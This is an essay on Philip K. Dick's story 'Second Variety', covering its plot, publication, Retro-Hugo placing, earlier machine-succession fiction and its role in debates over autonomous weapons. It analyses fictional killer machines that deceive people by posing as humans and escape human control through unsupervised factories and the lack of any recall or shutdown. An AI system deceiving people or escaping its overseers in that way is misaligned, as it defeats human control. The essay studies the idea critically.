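# The self-redesigning killer machines of Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety"

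## The story, its setting and its publication

*Second Variety* (1953), by Philip K. Dick, is a science-fiction story about robot weapons that escape the control of the army that built them. Late in a nuclear war between the Soviet Union and the United Nations (UN), the UN side relies on killing machines made in automatic factories deep underground, where no people work. The factories begin to produce models that no human planned, and some of these look and talk like people. An American officer, Major Joseph Hendricks, crosses the battlefield to negotiate with the Russians and gradually learns how many such models there are. The title refers to a model that the soldiers know must exist but cannot identify.

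### The war and the claws

The war has lasted six years when the story opens. The Soviet Union struck first and ruined most of North America. American disc-bombers, which had circled overhead for years before the war, then fell on Russia. Europe is a slag heap, and the story is set in what used to be Normandy. The governments of the American bloc fled to a base on the Moon in the first year, and the remaining American industry followed once Soviet parachutists began landing. Only the troops stayed on Earth, effectively defeated and hiding in cellars and sewers, a few thousand in one place and a platoon in another.

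The claws turned the war in the UN's favor. "Claw" is the soldiers' name for the robot weapons, and the early ones are small metal spheres on treads with two spinning blades. They track the warmth of living things, lie in wait under the ash and go for the throat. They are built behind the Soviet lines in underground factories that once made atomic projectiles. Claws attack soldiers from either side, so UN soldiers wear a tab, a metal wristband that gives off short, hard radiation and disables nearby claws.

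The first claws were slow, and the Russians shot them almost as fast as they crawled out. Later ones were quicker and bigger; some had feelers, some flew, and some jumped. Technicians on the Moon worked on these designs. Nobody wanted to be near the factories, and by the time of the story machines make the claws unsupervised. The UN side has used claws for almost a year and seems to be winning. Hendricks, setting out across the ash, sees a squat robot with waving arms go by and realises he has never seen that type before.

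### What happens

A lone Russian soldier runs toward a UN bunker. Claws kill him, saw up the body and carry the pieces away. Leone, a corporal whose tab protects him from the claws, goes out and finds a sealed aluminium tube in the dead man's hand. The message inside asks the UN command to send one officer of policy rank to the Soviet lines to discuss an urgent matter. Hendricks, who has not been outside in months, gets permission from the Moon Base to send someone and decides to go himself.

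On the way, a small boy with a teddy bear steps out of some ruins and asks to come along. He says he is David Edward Derring and is thirteen, though he looks about eight. David says little, does not know what claws are, and hands back the bread and mutton that Hendricks offers him. Hendricks reasons that there may be no claws in the area, that the boy may be a mutant used to special food, and that children who survived the war are often withdrawn. As the two approach the Soviet command post, Russian soldiers on a ridge fire past Hendricks and blow the boy apart. Wheels, relays and wiring spill out of the remains. David was a claw that was following Hendricks so that he would take it into a bunker.

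The shooters are Rudi Maxer, a Pole, and Klaus Epstein, an Austrian, both forced into the Soviet army. With them is Tasso, a young woman who says she is eighteen and Russian. They take Hendricks down into her cellar and explain why the Soviet side wanted to talk. About a week earlier, the Russians discovered that the claws were designing new types on their own, and that these imitated human beings. A lead lining protects the new types from the tabs, so they kill UN soldiers as readily as Russians. Each time, one machine gets into a bunker by looking helpless, then lets in the rest. Claws of David's type have just overrun the Soviet command post. Rudi and Klaus say they escaped because they were visiting Tasso.

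Two metal type plates hang on the cellar wall, each torn from a destroyed machine. The plate from a claw that passes for a wounded soldier is stamped I-V, and the one from a David is stamped III-V. A Second Variety must therefore exist, unless the factories abandoned it, but nobody knows what it looks like.

After dark Hendricks tries to reach his own bunker by radio and gets static. He wonders aloud whether the claws are a new species that will succeed man, and Rudi replies that they are machines with a job. Later Hendricks sits talking with Tasso behind a curtain. When he steps back into the kitchen, Klaus is holding a pistol against Rudi's stomach. Klaus fires and announces that he has destroyed the Second Variety. Tasso makes both men look at the bone, flesh and blood on the floor, which show that Rudi was human.

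Klaus says he panicked because he thought he heard Rudi whirr. Tasso suggests instead that Rudi had found out something about Klaus, and she reaches for the rifle. Hendricks refuses to allow a second killing. He tries the radio again, and a faint voice claiming to be Scott, one of his officers, tells him that everything is all right. He cannot tell whether it is really Scott.

The three set out for the UN lines in the morning. As they walk, Tasso remarks that each variety comes from a different factory and that there seems to be little communication between them. Hendricks asks how she knows so much about the claws, and Klaus adds that she saw very little. They reach the bunker at sunset, and Hendricks goes down alone among the small claws, which his tab still holds back. Over the radio he orders Scott to come up, then asks for Leone. Two flat, similar voices tell him to come down. He puts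 his foot on the first step, and two Davids climb toward him.

In the fight that follows, dozens of Davids pour out with Wounded Soldiers among them. Tasso throws a small globe from her belt at the entrance, and the blast stops most of the machines. It also cripples Hendricks's right arm and injures him internally, because he did not get down in time. She drags him away and leaves Klaus surrounded. Later Klaus comes limping after them, and Tasso shoots him in the chest, sending gears and wheels flying out. Hendricks concludes that Klaus was the Second Variety, and Tasso says she had always thought so. When he asks about the bomb, she answers, "We designed it," and he takes her to mean the Russians.

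Tasso now presses Hendricks for a way to the Moon Base. Hendricks remembers a rocket cruiser, hidden beneath a ruined well for the senior officer's escape, with a lock that opens only for him. They reach it before the claws catch them, but it has only one seat. He lunges for it and she knocks him down with her pistol. She then offers to have a ship sent back for him if he tells her how to reach the base. Hendricks scratches a map of the Moon in the ash and gives her the recognition signal, a sequence of red and green flares. She throws the pistol where he can't reach it until the hatch has closed, and takes off.

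Wandering back, Hendricks finds the wreck of Klaus, whose type plate is marked IV—IV. Klaus was a Fourth Variety, so the Second is still at large. Three Davids and a Wounded Soldier approach over the ash, with two identical Tassos behind them. He fires until more come over the rise, five or six in a line. Tasso is the Second Variety, and he has given one of them the ship and the code that will bring her down safely at the last human headquarters. Each Tasso carries the same bomb on her belt. As they reach for him, Hendricks understands that one of the factories designed it for use against the other varieties, and he feels a little better. The story ends there, without describing what happens on the Moon.

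### Who is what

Rudi is the only human among Hendricks's three companions in the cellar. Klaus and Tasso are machines of different varieties, and each spends the night trying to cast suspicion on someone else.

| Variety | Disguise | Type plate | Part in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wounded Soldier, one-legged, with a crutch | I-V | Brings down the Soviet north wing before the story opens; appears at the UN bunker |
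| Second | Tasso, a young woman in Russian uniform | Never seen | Destroys Klaus, takes the rocket to the Moon |
| Third | David, a boy with a teddy bear | III-V | Follows Hendricks; overruns the Soviet command post and, with the First, the UN bunker |
| Fourth | Klaus, an Austrian soldier | IV—IV | Kills Rudi and accuses him of being the Second |

The plate inside Klaus does not end in V, as the other two do, and some retellings correct it to IV-V without noting the change. Dick never explains the second numeral or says that the list of types is complete. Hendricks, looking at Klaus's plate, thinks there may be many more. The teddy bears are weapons too. When a David drops its bear, the bear runs at the victim by itself.

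A second reading reveals hints about Tasso. Asked where she got her uniform, she says someone gave it to her, and she is vague about the size of the cellar she lives in. The one sign that might have warned Hendricks about the David was that the boy refused food, but Tasso drinks coffee, smokes and naps. Alex Ebel's drawings in the original magazine expose two of the disguises. In the illustrated text from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, the picture of a woman's body with a robotic head and hand comes just before Tasso asks for another cigarette. The review *second variety*, at SFF Remembrance, therefore advises newcomers to find an edition without the pictures.

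### What the summaries add

Most people first learn the plot from a blurb, and the blurbs are unreliable on whether the machines, called claws, are sentient, which is the most important question for interpreting the story. Project Gutenberg's automatically generated summary says that "self-replicating assassin robots have gained sentience". Neither "sentience" nor "replicate" occurs in the story. No scene shows a claw gaining sentience, and no character claims to know that one has. The closest the story comes is when Hendricks reflects that the claws are alive "from any practical standpoint", but he is describing how they behave. He says something similar to Rudi, who flatly disagrees.

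The story gives more support to the term "self-replicating". Rudi complains that the Americans let the claws "stamp themselves, repair themselves", which comes close to describing machines that make others of their kind. Elsewhere, however, the narration says that automatic machinery below ground does the stamping, and the reader never sees inside a factory. Gregg Margarite, introducing an audio recording of the story, says the claws "reproduce and redesign themselves" in unmanned factories. This summarizes Rudi's speech fairly, but it states as fact what the characters only infer. SFF Remembrance goes further and says the claws run the factories and program their successors. That may be right, but it is a guess, because Dick writes very little about how the factories work.

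### Writing and publication

Dick (1928–1982) was new to professional writing when he wrote "Second Variety". The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Dick, Philip K* dates his first published science fiction to July 1952. The bibliographical page *Second Variety*, on a site devoted to his work, says that his agents, the Scott Meredith Literary Agency, received the manuscript on 3 October that year. The story's length is usually given as about 16,000 words, but the plain text that Wolfram Research published as *Second Variety* (2016) has 15,230. The agency received a sequel, "Jon's World", less than three weeks after the first story, and it was published in 1954.

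*Space Science Fiction*, a digest-sized magazine edited by Lester del Rey, published "Second Variety" in its May 1953 issue and folded the same year. At least sixteen anthologies included the story between 1954 and 2001, starting with a collection of the year's best science fiction. Kingsley Amis and Robert Conquest chose it for *Spectrum II* in 1962, and it appeared in *Machines That Kill* in 1984. It was also in Dick's 1957 collection *The Variable Man*.

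*Second Variety* is also the title of two different books. According to SF Encyclopedia, one is the second volume of the 1987 *Collected Stories* and the other is an expanded 1991 paperback of the third volume. The magazine text is free to read online because Project Gutenberg's volunteers searched for a renewal of the American copyright and found none. A film version, *Screamers*, came out in 1995.

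The story won no prize in its own time. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on the Hugo Awards, which began in 1953, but the 1954 convention gave none. The rules allow a later convention to fill such a gap, and the 2004 convention in Boston did so for work from 1953. The Hugo Awards' page *1954 Retro-Hugo Awards* lists the story among five finalists for best novelette, the category between short story and novella. *The 1953 Retrospective Hugo Award Winners* (2004), printed in the convention's newsletter, The Triplanetary Gazette, ranks it second to James Blish's "Earthman, Come Home." The voters were choosing fifty years later and knew what Dick had gone on to write, so the result is poor evidence of what readers thought in 1953.

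### Natural selection and design

Hendricks uses the word "evolution" for what the claws are doing, and reviewers repeat it, but things can improve from one generation to the next through either natural selection or design. In natural selection, a population changes because some inherited variants leave more copies than others. Suppose that a lawn has dandelions with tall and short stalks, and that the seedlings take after their parents. A weekly mowing cuts off the tall flowers before they seed and misses the short ones, so each year a larger share of the dandelions are short, although nobody planned it. Design starts with a purpose. If the mower's manufacturer hears complaints about the surviving flowers, an engineer can draw a new model with a lower blade, making the whole change in one step instead of building many random mowers to see which sell. A machine that did the engineer's work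 and drew up the plans for later machines would be doing self-design. If it only copied itself, with occasional chance errors, and the better copies made more copies, its descendants would change as the dandelions do. Rudi, who has seen the results at closer range than Hendricks, says that the claws are making up new designs and does not speak of evolution.

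## The view that the claws are a new species

Hendricks himself suggests, as he prepares to try the radio during his night in Tasso's cellar, that the new types may be "the beginning of a new species", the "race to come after man". Rudi replies that there is no race after man, only mechanical killers that the Americans made to destroy. Hendricks agrees that the claws look that way now, but he thinks that after the war, when no humans remain to destroy, "their real potentialities will begin to show." Rudi protests that he is talking as if they were alive. "Aren't they?" Hendricks asks. Rudi repeats that they are machines, and Klaus, who is himself a claw, tells Hendricks to get on with his call.

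Hendricks claims that the claws are already alive and predicts that they will become something other than killers once people are gone. He had decided that they were alive earlier that day, while crossing the ash, based on things a soldier can observe. The claws creep, hide and spring at a man's throat. They repair themselves, and better ones keep coming although nobody goes near the factories. His phrase "from any practical standpoint" implies that a soldier has to deal with anything that hunts, hides and mends itself as he would with an animal, whether or not it has feelings or consciousness. A few sentences later he reflects that the claws do their job well, and Rudi will use the word "job" against him. The two men hardly differ about what the claws do, but they disagree about whether something designed for a job can also be alive.

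### Animals in the ash

Most of Dick's comparisons support Hendricks's view that the claws are a new species. Soldiers watching the screen in the UN bunker say the claws come "like flies" and that there is not much game left for them. Hendricks sees one fold itself back into the ash like a "hideous metal crab". Klaus compares the Davids around the Soviet bunker to ants, and one of the two soldiers in the cellar says the new types advance like a horde of locusts. The narration calls the smallest claws "the baby ones".

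Similes like these are weak evidence on their own. Soldiers might compare anything that arrives in large numbers to ants or flies without thinking it was alive. During the talk by the open lid, one of the men also says the Davids are inexorable, "Not like living things."

The real animals in the story are better evidence, because Dick describes them in the language of biology. While scanning a ridge for Russians, Hendricks thinks of the big black rats that have survived the claws, mutants that build shelters out of saliva and ash. He calls this "Adaptation." The next morning a lizard exactly the color of the ash runs across a rock, and Klaus says, "Perfect adaptation." The claws live in the same ash, burrow into it to hide, and also catch the rats. They are the top predators of a small ecosystem in which the other survivors have changed too. Hendricks thinks people are changing as well. He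 takes David for a mutant and reflects that life will never be the same. He is right that the boy is something new, but he doesn't know that David is a claw.

Klaus adds that the lizard proves Lysenko right. Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who taught, with Stalin's backing, that organisms pass on to their offspring the changes they undergo during life. The doctrine was bad biology, but it fits Klaus fairly well because he is a machine. If a factory learned that the Russians shot metal spheres on sight, it could build that lesson into the next model, and Klaus may be one such model.

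### Machines that design their offspring

Taylor and Dorin, who research artificial life (systems built on biological principles), read the story much as Hendricks would. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) traces 150 years of writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, and calls "Second Variety" the "most explicit exploration" of the subject in early science fiction. In their account, the claws become able to repair and manufacture themselves and then to design their own offspring, and humanlike "species" of killer robots then emerge. They quote Hendricks's speech about the race to come after man but leave out Rudi's reply.

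Taylor and Dorin's superlative is open to challenge, because at least one of the older stories they discuss shows a machine building its successor in full view, whereas nobody in "Second Variety" sees inside a factory. Dick does give an unusually detailed line of descent, from the first slow spheres to machines that imitate people. Taylor and Dorin also use "evolution" broadly enough to include deliberate design, so their reading does not require the claws to meet a strict definition of natural selection.

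Self-design matters to Taylor and Dorin (2020) because it can speed up evolution. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, they explain that a machine that intentionally designs an improved version of itself does not have to wait for helpful mutations to occur by chance. If an improvement also makes the next model a better designer, the following improvement may come sooner and go further. They call this "a kind of supercharged evolutionary process" and connect it with current debates about artificial intelligence that can improve its own design. In 2020 they knew of no serious scientific work on self-designing machines. The closest they had found was research on machines that pass on what they acquire during their working lives, as Lysenko believed living things do.

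The claws change fast, and the lead lining that defeats the tabs is the sort of correction a designer makes. But the story shows no improvement in the factories that design the claws, so readers cannot tell whether each round of design makes the next one easier.

### From Butler to Campbell

The idea that machines might succeed people was ninety years old when Dick used it. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it appeared, and in June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines." By designing machines, Butler wrote, we are "creating our own successors". He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought this might be quite comfortable, because the machines would still depend on people for food, repairs and offspring, and so would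 treat them kindly. Then he imagined machines with their own reproductive organs. He ended by urging people to destroy every machine, and warned that if they could not bring themselves to do it, their servitude had already begun.

In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), people still design the machines, but to their own harm. They spend enormous labor on making machines that "breed better and better" because they believe it is profitable, and the machines live like parasites on this desire for profit. Human bodies meanwhile degenerate, because machinery makes the strong and the weak equal and natural selection no longer favors strength.

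Claws are made in factories, not by other claws, which might seem to count against Hendricks's view, but *Erewhon* also offers a reply to this objection. Butler argued that machines made by other machines are no less lifelike because they cannot copy themselves one by one. Flowers need bees to reproduce, and only a few of the ants in a colony breed. On that reasoning, an underground factory and its claws form one reproducing whole, with the factory as the queen. The claws even behave like foraging ants when they carry off the pieces of the Russian runner, although Dick never says where or why. Taylor and Dorin's *Afterword* (2024) describes an earlier magazine story with much the same arrangement, "The Mechanical Mice" (1941) by Maurice G. Hugi and Eric Frank Russell, in which a "Robot Mother" sends out small workers for the raw materials it needs to reproduce.

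The comparison between the factories and ant queens breaks down because an ant colony produces new queens, but nothing in "Second Variety" suggests that an underground factory has ever built another factory. People built the ones that Hendricks knows about. If those factories wore out, the claws would die out, unless the machines had learned to replace them. The factories in Dick's "Autofac" (1955) do send out the seeds of new factories.

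In "Automata" (1929), by the British writer S. Fowler Wright, machines stop needing humans to service them. They reproduce and design their own offspring, and the human race becomes extinct. The story presents this as the inevitable next stage of evolution and suggests that only "a war sufficiently disastrous to destroy the world's machinery" could have prevented it. SF Encyclopedia's *Wright, S Fowler* describes "Automata" as a trilogy of parables, while the *Afterword* calls it the earliest story in the cheap fiction magazines to focus explicitly on the long-term evolution of machines.

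*The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932) goes further and shows machines building their successors. In 2538, machines support about two million people, most of whom spend their time on games and adventure. Invaders from another star arrive with a green ray that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. In a day the machines build F-1, a new brain that holds all the accumulated science of people and machines. F-1 uses a hint about the hydrogen atom from Roal, a human scientist, to build F-2, a smaller and more powerful machine, and burns out its own generators in the process. F-2 judges the older type not worth repairing and absorbs the remains. It then designs a being of pure force, but destroys it when it attacks. F-2's second attempt succeeds, and the new being sends the invaders home without killing them.

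By then the ray has already killed everyone except Roal and his colleague Trest, whom the machines sheltered under a dome. Roal accepts the outcome because "the machine can evolve, change far more swiftly than life". F-2 calls the machines the heirs of man and promises to complete humanity's dreams. The machines do the designing in this story, although a human guess supplies the decisive idea, and they take the place of the people they fought to save.

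### Successors built to kill

Dick changed the purpose for which people first build the machines. Campbell's story is also about a war, and violent machines had already appeared in Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), which the *Afterword* also describes. In Hamilton's story, an artificial brain escapes from its inventor and builds giants that attack nearby towns. Campbell's machines exist to cooperate and help, and they find it hard to understand why anyone would destroy merely to possess. When the invaders come, the machines have to make weapons out of blasting explosives and a heat ray developed for furnaces. Dick's technicians on the Moon set out to make something that would find living people and kill them, and the factories start from that goal when they take over the design work.

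The change makes the succession much harder to welcome. Roal can die consoled because the machines will carry on the science he spent his life on. Hendricks lacks that comfort because war is the only human activity the claws are known to have taken over, and any peaceful achievements exist only in the future he imagines.

Dick also reverses Wright's one hope, that a terrible enough war might destroy the machinery before it replaced people. In "Second Variety" the underground factories have survived such a war, and the claws exist because the losing side was desperate. The claws evolve in less than a year, whereas Wright's machines take ages and Campbell's take six centuries. This speed is one reason why Hendricks is still arguing about whether the claws are a species when they have already overrun the Soviet command post.

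### Rudi's objection

Rudi thinks it is a mistake to see the claws as humanity's successors. People made them to destroy, he says, and "That's all they can do." On this view, if such machines killed everyone, humanity would end and nothing would take its place, just as a minefield that outlasts the army that laid it does not succeed that army.

This is a strong reply to Hendricks's prediction. He has no evidence about how the claws would behave in peacetime, and the story ends before there is any. He could point out that things can acquire new uses, as feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm long before they helped any animal to fly. But this shows only that the claws might find another use for their abilities, and gives no reason to expect that they will.

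Hendricks would have a stronger argument if he started from Rudi's own report that the claws make up new designs. If that is right, they can do more than destroy. They can work out why a model fails and draw up a better one, and the humanlike varieties can invent a life story and keep it up in conversation. The technicians who designed the first claws wanted them to kill Russians, so the bomb on Tasso's belt, a weapon against other claws, suggests that the machines have acquired an aim that nobody gave them, even if it is also a violent one.

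Tasso's remarks about human workmanship are the best evidence that the claws might have interests besides killing. By the fire after the fight at the bunker, she takes her pistol apart and says, half-aloud, that it is a beautiful gun, superbly built. Later, in the pressure seat of the rocket, she tells Hendricks, who does not yet know that she is a claw, that she admires his people's work and that their creations are their greatest achievement. She already has the map and the signal code, so she has little to gain by flattering him.

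A reader who sides with Rudi can say that Tasso's admiration is only small talk, part of her disguise, or that a machine that designs weapons must be able to tell good work from bad. Both explanations are plausible, and the things she admires, a pistol and a military rocket, favor Rudi's view. But a machine that can judge workmanship could apply that ability to other things, so the story gives some support to Hendricks's guess about the claws' "real potentialities."

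## The view that the claws are weapons doing what they were ordered to do

Tasso disputes Hendricks's idea that the claws are a new species more bluntly than anyone else. On the morning walk toward the UN lines, Klaus wonders where it will end, now that machines are so much like people. "They're doing what you Yanks designed them to do," she answers, and adds that the Americans designed them to hunt out human life and destroy it wherever they find it. If she is right, the claws have not rebelled, and the underground factories are still making the weapon the army wanted.

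Hendricks had heard much the same in the cellar the evening before. Rudi told him the disaster was the Americans' fault. Klaus called the claws inflexible machines with one purpose. When Hendricks touched his tab and began to ask whether the new types respected it, one of the others replied that Russians, Americans, Poles and Germans were all the same to the machines, which were "carrying out the original idea."

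Klaus and Tasso are claws themselves, so they may be lying. A man who expects inflexible killers is less likely to suspect a young woman who smokes and finds the walk dreary. But Rudi is human and agrees with them, and Tasso's conduct supports what she says. Once the bunkers have fallen, the largest group of people Hendricks knows of is on the Moon, and she spends the night getting him to tell her how to reach it. A machine with orders to find human life wherever it is would go there next. Those orders are enough to explain the ending, without hatred of people or a plan for a machine society.

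### How the army loses control

Dick tells the history of the claws in a few pages, as Hendricks remembers it while crossing the ash. No one ever decides to hand the war over to machines, and a sensible officer might have approved each step.

The UN side was losing. Its disc-bombers, which were already automatic, had not saved America. Apart from the few projectiles the Moon Base fired each day, almost nothing opposed the Soviet parachutists, who wore the first really effective anti-radiation equipment. Hendricks asks himself how artificial fighters got started and answers, "Necessity."

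The new weapon then worked so well that nobody wanted to question it. A week before the story opens, one of the big claws with stalks got into a Soviet bunker and killed a platoon before the men could close the lid. The UN soldiers who share this news don't like the claws. Eric, who is on watch when the Russian runner dies, says they give him the creeps. Hendricks hates them and thinks something is wrong with them, but then he remarks that they seem to be winning the war, guesses that this is good, and gets ready to leave.

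Meanwhile people stayed away from the factories. Dick's stated reason is fear, though inspecting factories behind the Soviet lines would have been hard in any case. The claws were useful because they killed anyone who came close, which also kept people from supervising them. The best designers worked on the Moon, about 240,000 miles from the machines they were improving. When Hendricks, the senior officer of his bunker, meets the unfamiliar squat robot on the ash, he hurries on without reporting it. Later the machines take over the designing too.

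By this time the Russians know more about the claws than the Americans do, but the claws make it hard for them to deliver a warning. The runner is carrying an offer to talk when the claws cut him to pieces in front of a UN bunker. Human sentries might have killed him too, since Eric was eager to shoot, but an officer could have ordered them to let an envoy through, and no one in the story can give a claw that order. Hendricks counts on the Russians having given it to their own sentries when he walks up to their ridge waving his arm.

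The attempt to negotiate also came very late. The Russians had known of the new designs for about a week, but the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, did not decide to approach the UN side until the morning of the runner's death. The Davids overran the command post that same day.

### The tab

A UN soldier's only protection against his own side's claws is the tab on his wrist. It emits radiation that disables nearby claws, but it does not identify him as a friend. When Leone walks away from the runner's body, the claws behind him start moving again. Their task has not changed, and the tab only keeps them from carrying it out on its wearer at close range. They will attack any soldier who loses his tab, whatever his uniform. Nobody in the story can switch the claws off, recall them or declare an area closed to them.

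The tabs also don't protect people who were never given one. Hendricks thinks David is a child alone in the ruins, and can only tell him that he is lucky the claws have not found him.

Engineers would call the tab a single point of failure, a part with no backup whose breakdown brings down the whole system. The new varieties get around it with their lead lining. Dick does not say how a factory came to add the lining, but it follows easily from the original order, since a tab and a Soviet rifle both stop the claws from reaching living people. The army had made its own men's safety depend on a device they wore, and had never made sparing them part of the claws' purpose.

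The tab is more treacherous because it fails only in part. When Hendricks returns to his bunker, he tells Klaus that it will keep him safe from the claws around the entrance, and it does. A sphere races at him, stops a few feet away and retreats. Two of the big claws with feelers follow him at a distance. He knows by now that the tab is useless against a David, but the army has given him nothing to replace it, so he has to judge by a voice on the radio whether his men are still alive.

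### "They would have"

After the runner's death, Eric says he sometimes thinks they were better off before the claws. Leone lights a cigarette with unsteady hands and replies, "If we hadn't invented them, they would have." A little later Hendricks says he wishes nobody had invented the claws, and one of his men gives him almost the same answer, which Hendricks, like Eric, doesn't dispute.

This is the usual defense of building a weapon in an arms race. Leone assumes that the Russians were going to build claws anyway and that it was better to have them first. If both assumptions are correct, claws would have existed even if the Americans had refused to build them, and only their targets would have been different.

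Dick gives little support to the assumption about the Russians. The claws have been in use for almost a year, and the Russians have shot enough of them to have plenty of wreckage to study, yet no Soviet claw appears. Hendricks, scanning the ridge near their command post, thinks that he would have claws all around it if it were his. The Russians had been winning without such a weapon, so they had less reason to take the risk. Leone could answer that they struck first, that their equipment was good, and that a year is not long. He may be right, but he is excusing his own side with a guess about the enemy's intentions.

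Having the claws first helped the UN troops for a time, and they would probably have lost the war without them. That advantage ended when the factories made varieties that ignored the tabs. After that, it didn't matter whose claws they were, since Soviet claws with the same purpose and as little supervision would have killed the same people.

Leone's excuse is also too narrow. It might justify inventing the claws, but not leaving the factories unattended or relying entirely on a wristband, and those two choices kill the men in his bunker. An army in a hurry will be tempted to use the same excuse for all three decisions. By fighting on with the claws, the UN side avoided defeat for a year but put everyone at risk, including the few million people who, as Hendricks recalls, were still surviving in Canada and South America.

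Activist and writer Pete Dolack's ZNetwork essay on the story, *Killing Ourselves With Technology*, centers on this excuse. He extends it to shooting first and bombing first, and points out that it would justify anything. If any country can use the argument for any weapon, nobody can use it to tell a necessary weapon from a reckless one. Dolack mistakenly calls the tab a belt, but he quotes Leone's sentence exactly.

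### The Cold War of 1952 and 1953

When *Space Science Fiction* published the story in May 1953, a real American-led army under the UN flag had been fighting in Korea since 1950 against North Korean and Chinese forces that the Soviet Union supplied. The United States had exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, about a month after Dick's agents received the manuscript. Stalin died in March 1953, and the armistice in Korea came in July. The magazine introduced the story with the warning that humans had to stop fighting one another, if they still could, now that the claws were copying them.

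Dick blames both sides. The Soviet Union starts the war and forces a Pole into its army. When Klaus compares the Davids to identical ants, Tasso calls them "Perfect socialism", with all the citizens interchangeable. This is a standard American joke about communism, but she is describing machines that came out of American factories.

Leone's belief that the other side would have done it was common in the science fiction of the time. Shippey (2016) traces the same fear through many other stories, though not "Second Variety", in a 1979 essay reprinted in *Hard Reading*. His earliest example is Robert Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory" (1941), in which the United States develops a deadly radioactive dust and supplies it to Britain for use on Berlin. Other countries can rediscover the secret, so many nations could end up using the dust on one another. The characters respond by grounding all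 aircraft and creating an international patrol of bombers that carry the dust, although nobody can say who will control the patrol. Shippey finds that the story already contains the Cold War logic that people could understand an inhumane act if they feared someone else would do it first.

A phrase from these magazines, "steam-engine time", expresses Leone's assumption more carefully. A character in Raymond F. Jones's "The School" (1954) explains that when a culture is ready for the steam engine, somebody will invent it, no matter who is alive. Writers such as Wilson Tucker thought Russian scientists could have worked out for themselves how to build the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949, while many American politicians blamed treason.

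That supports Leone's view of the enemy, but the writers drew a different lesson from it. They argued that keeping a discovery secret is futile if rivals will make it anyway. Shippey recounts that Eisenhower suggested in 1945 that the United States share its nuclear information to prevent an arms race. So "they would have" can be a reason to come to terms with an enemy early. In Dick's story, the Russians propose talks only when neither side can control the claws.

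The governments in "Second Variety" also fail in an unusual way for the period, because they hardly interfere at all. In Shippey's examples, security agents hound scientists and lock up their results, and the writers usually complain that the state interferes too much. Dick is closer to Judith Merril's *Shadow on the Hearth* (1950), in which a suburban mother realises that a cuddly toy left out in radioactive rain has made her daughter ill. Unlike David's teddy bear, which was designed as a weapon, Merril's toy becomes deadly by accident.

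### Critics and anthologists

Martin H. Greenberg co-edited two 1984 anthologies that placed the story under different themes. He compiled *Machines That Kill* with Fred Saberhagen, whose own best-known stories are about self-reproducing war machines called berserkers, and *Robots, Androids, and Mechanical Oddities*, a collection of Dick's work, with Patricia Warrick. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Warrick, Patricia S*, her criticism centered on the relationship between human beings and their "Cybernetic offspring". An anthology's title proves little about what a story means, but Greenberg and Saberhagen found this one suitable for a collection about weapons.

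*Philip K. Dick and the Umbrella of Light* (Angus Taylor, 1975) gives the story only one sentence. Taylor is interested in Dick's machines as self-organizing systems, which keep themselves going in a universe that tends toward disorder. In "Second Variety", he writes, such systems take human form, so that illusion and reality begin to be mistaken for each other. He does not treat the story as a warning about weapons, and he takes his examples of technology in the hands of megalomaniacs from two of Dick's novels, *The Man in the High Castle* and *Dr. Bloodmoney*.

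Dick's "The Preserving Machine", which Angus Taylor also discusses, helps show how much the weapons reading explains. Doctor Labyrinth fears that great music will not survive, so he builds a device that turns scores into living animals. The animals change in order to survive, in ways he can't direct, and he realises that a thing begins to exist on its own once someone has made it. Dick evidently thought that any creation might escape its maker, even when nobody wanted a weapon. Labyrinth is left sad and humiliated, whereas the claws were built to kill, and almost everyone dies as they get better at it.

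### The story in the debate over autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a person approving each attack, and the claws are an obvious fictional example. An exhibition by Vanderbilt University's libraries presents the story as a cautionary tale about autonomous drones and AI warfare. A new audiobook appeared in April 2026 with a blurb about "autonomous weapons" that "hunt without mercy" and the danger of weapons that think for themselves. As advertising, the blurb shows what a publisher now expects to attract listeners. Dolack uses the story to argue against a Pentagon program to develop such weapons. He doubts that anyone could control them once they were in use.

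Even the first claws were more than mines. Lightspeed, a science-fiction magazine, defines a robot as a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and does it. A land mine does not qualify, because it only reacts to a simple trigger such as a footstep. The claws look for warmth, chase what they find and learn to lie in wait. Like mines, though, they can't tell a soldier from a civilian or a friend from an enemy.

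Vanderbilt's librarians write that the machines "exceed their programmed limits". That fits the lead lining only if the tab was a limit in the machines' own program, but Dick describes it as a device that disables them from outside. If the claws broke their instructions, the engineers needed to make them more obedient. But if the claws were following instructions, as Rudi and Tasso maintain, more obedience would have made things worse, and somebody should have given them a different task or kept the means to stop them.

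Dolack's conclusion is broader than the story can support. The claws escape human control because people chose to leave the factories unsupervised and to build machines they could not recall. Autonomous weapons that people build, inspect and can switch off might still kill the wrong people, but they would not escape in the way Dick describes.

Others object to using such stories in the debate at all. Ed Finn, who studies science and the imagination at Arizona State University, argued in The New York Times that tales of killer robots are a dangerous way to think about artificial intelligence because they influence decisions about how such systems should work. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018) describes how the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave explain such influence. They argue that audiences form "synthetic experiences",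 mental pictures built from fiction, which affect how people understand the world and behave in politics. A reader of "Second Variety" might come away feeling as if he had seen a real autonomous weapon run out of control.

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether fiction has this effect on opinion. They published the experiment in 2018 and summarized it for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, which would have put science fiction in their minds before they gave their opinions. Young and Carpenter also examined whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers.

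Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if the questions about films came first, but this held only for the most devoted fans. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, they gave moral, philosophical and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for a ban campaign stayed the same whether or not the question included the words "killer robots".

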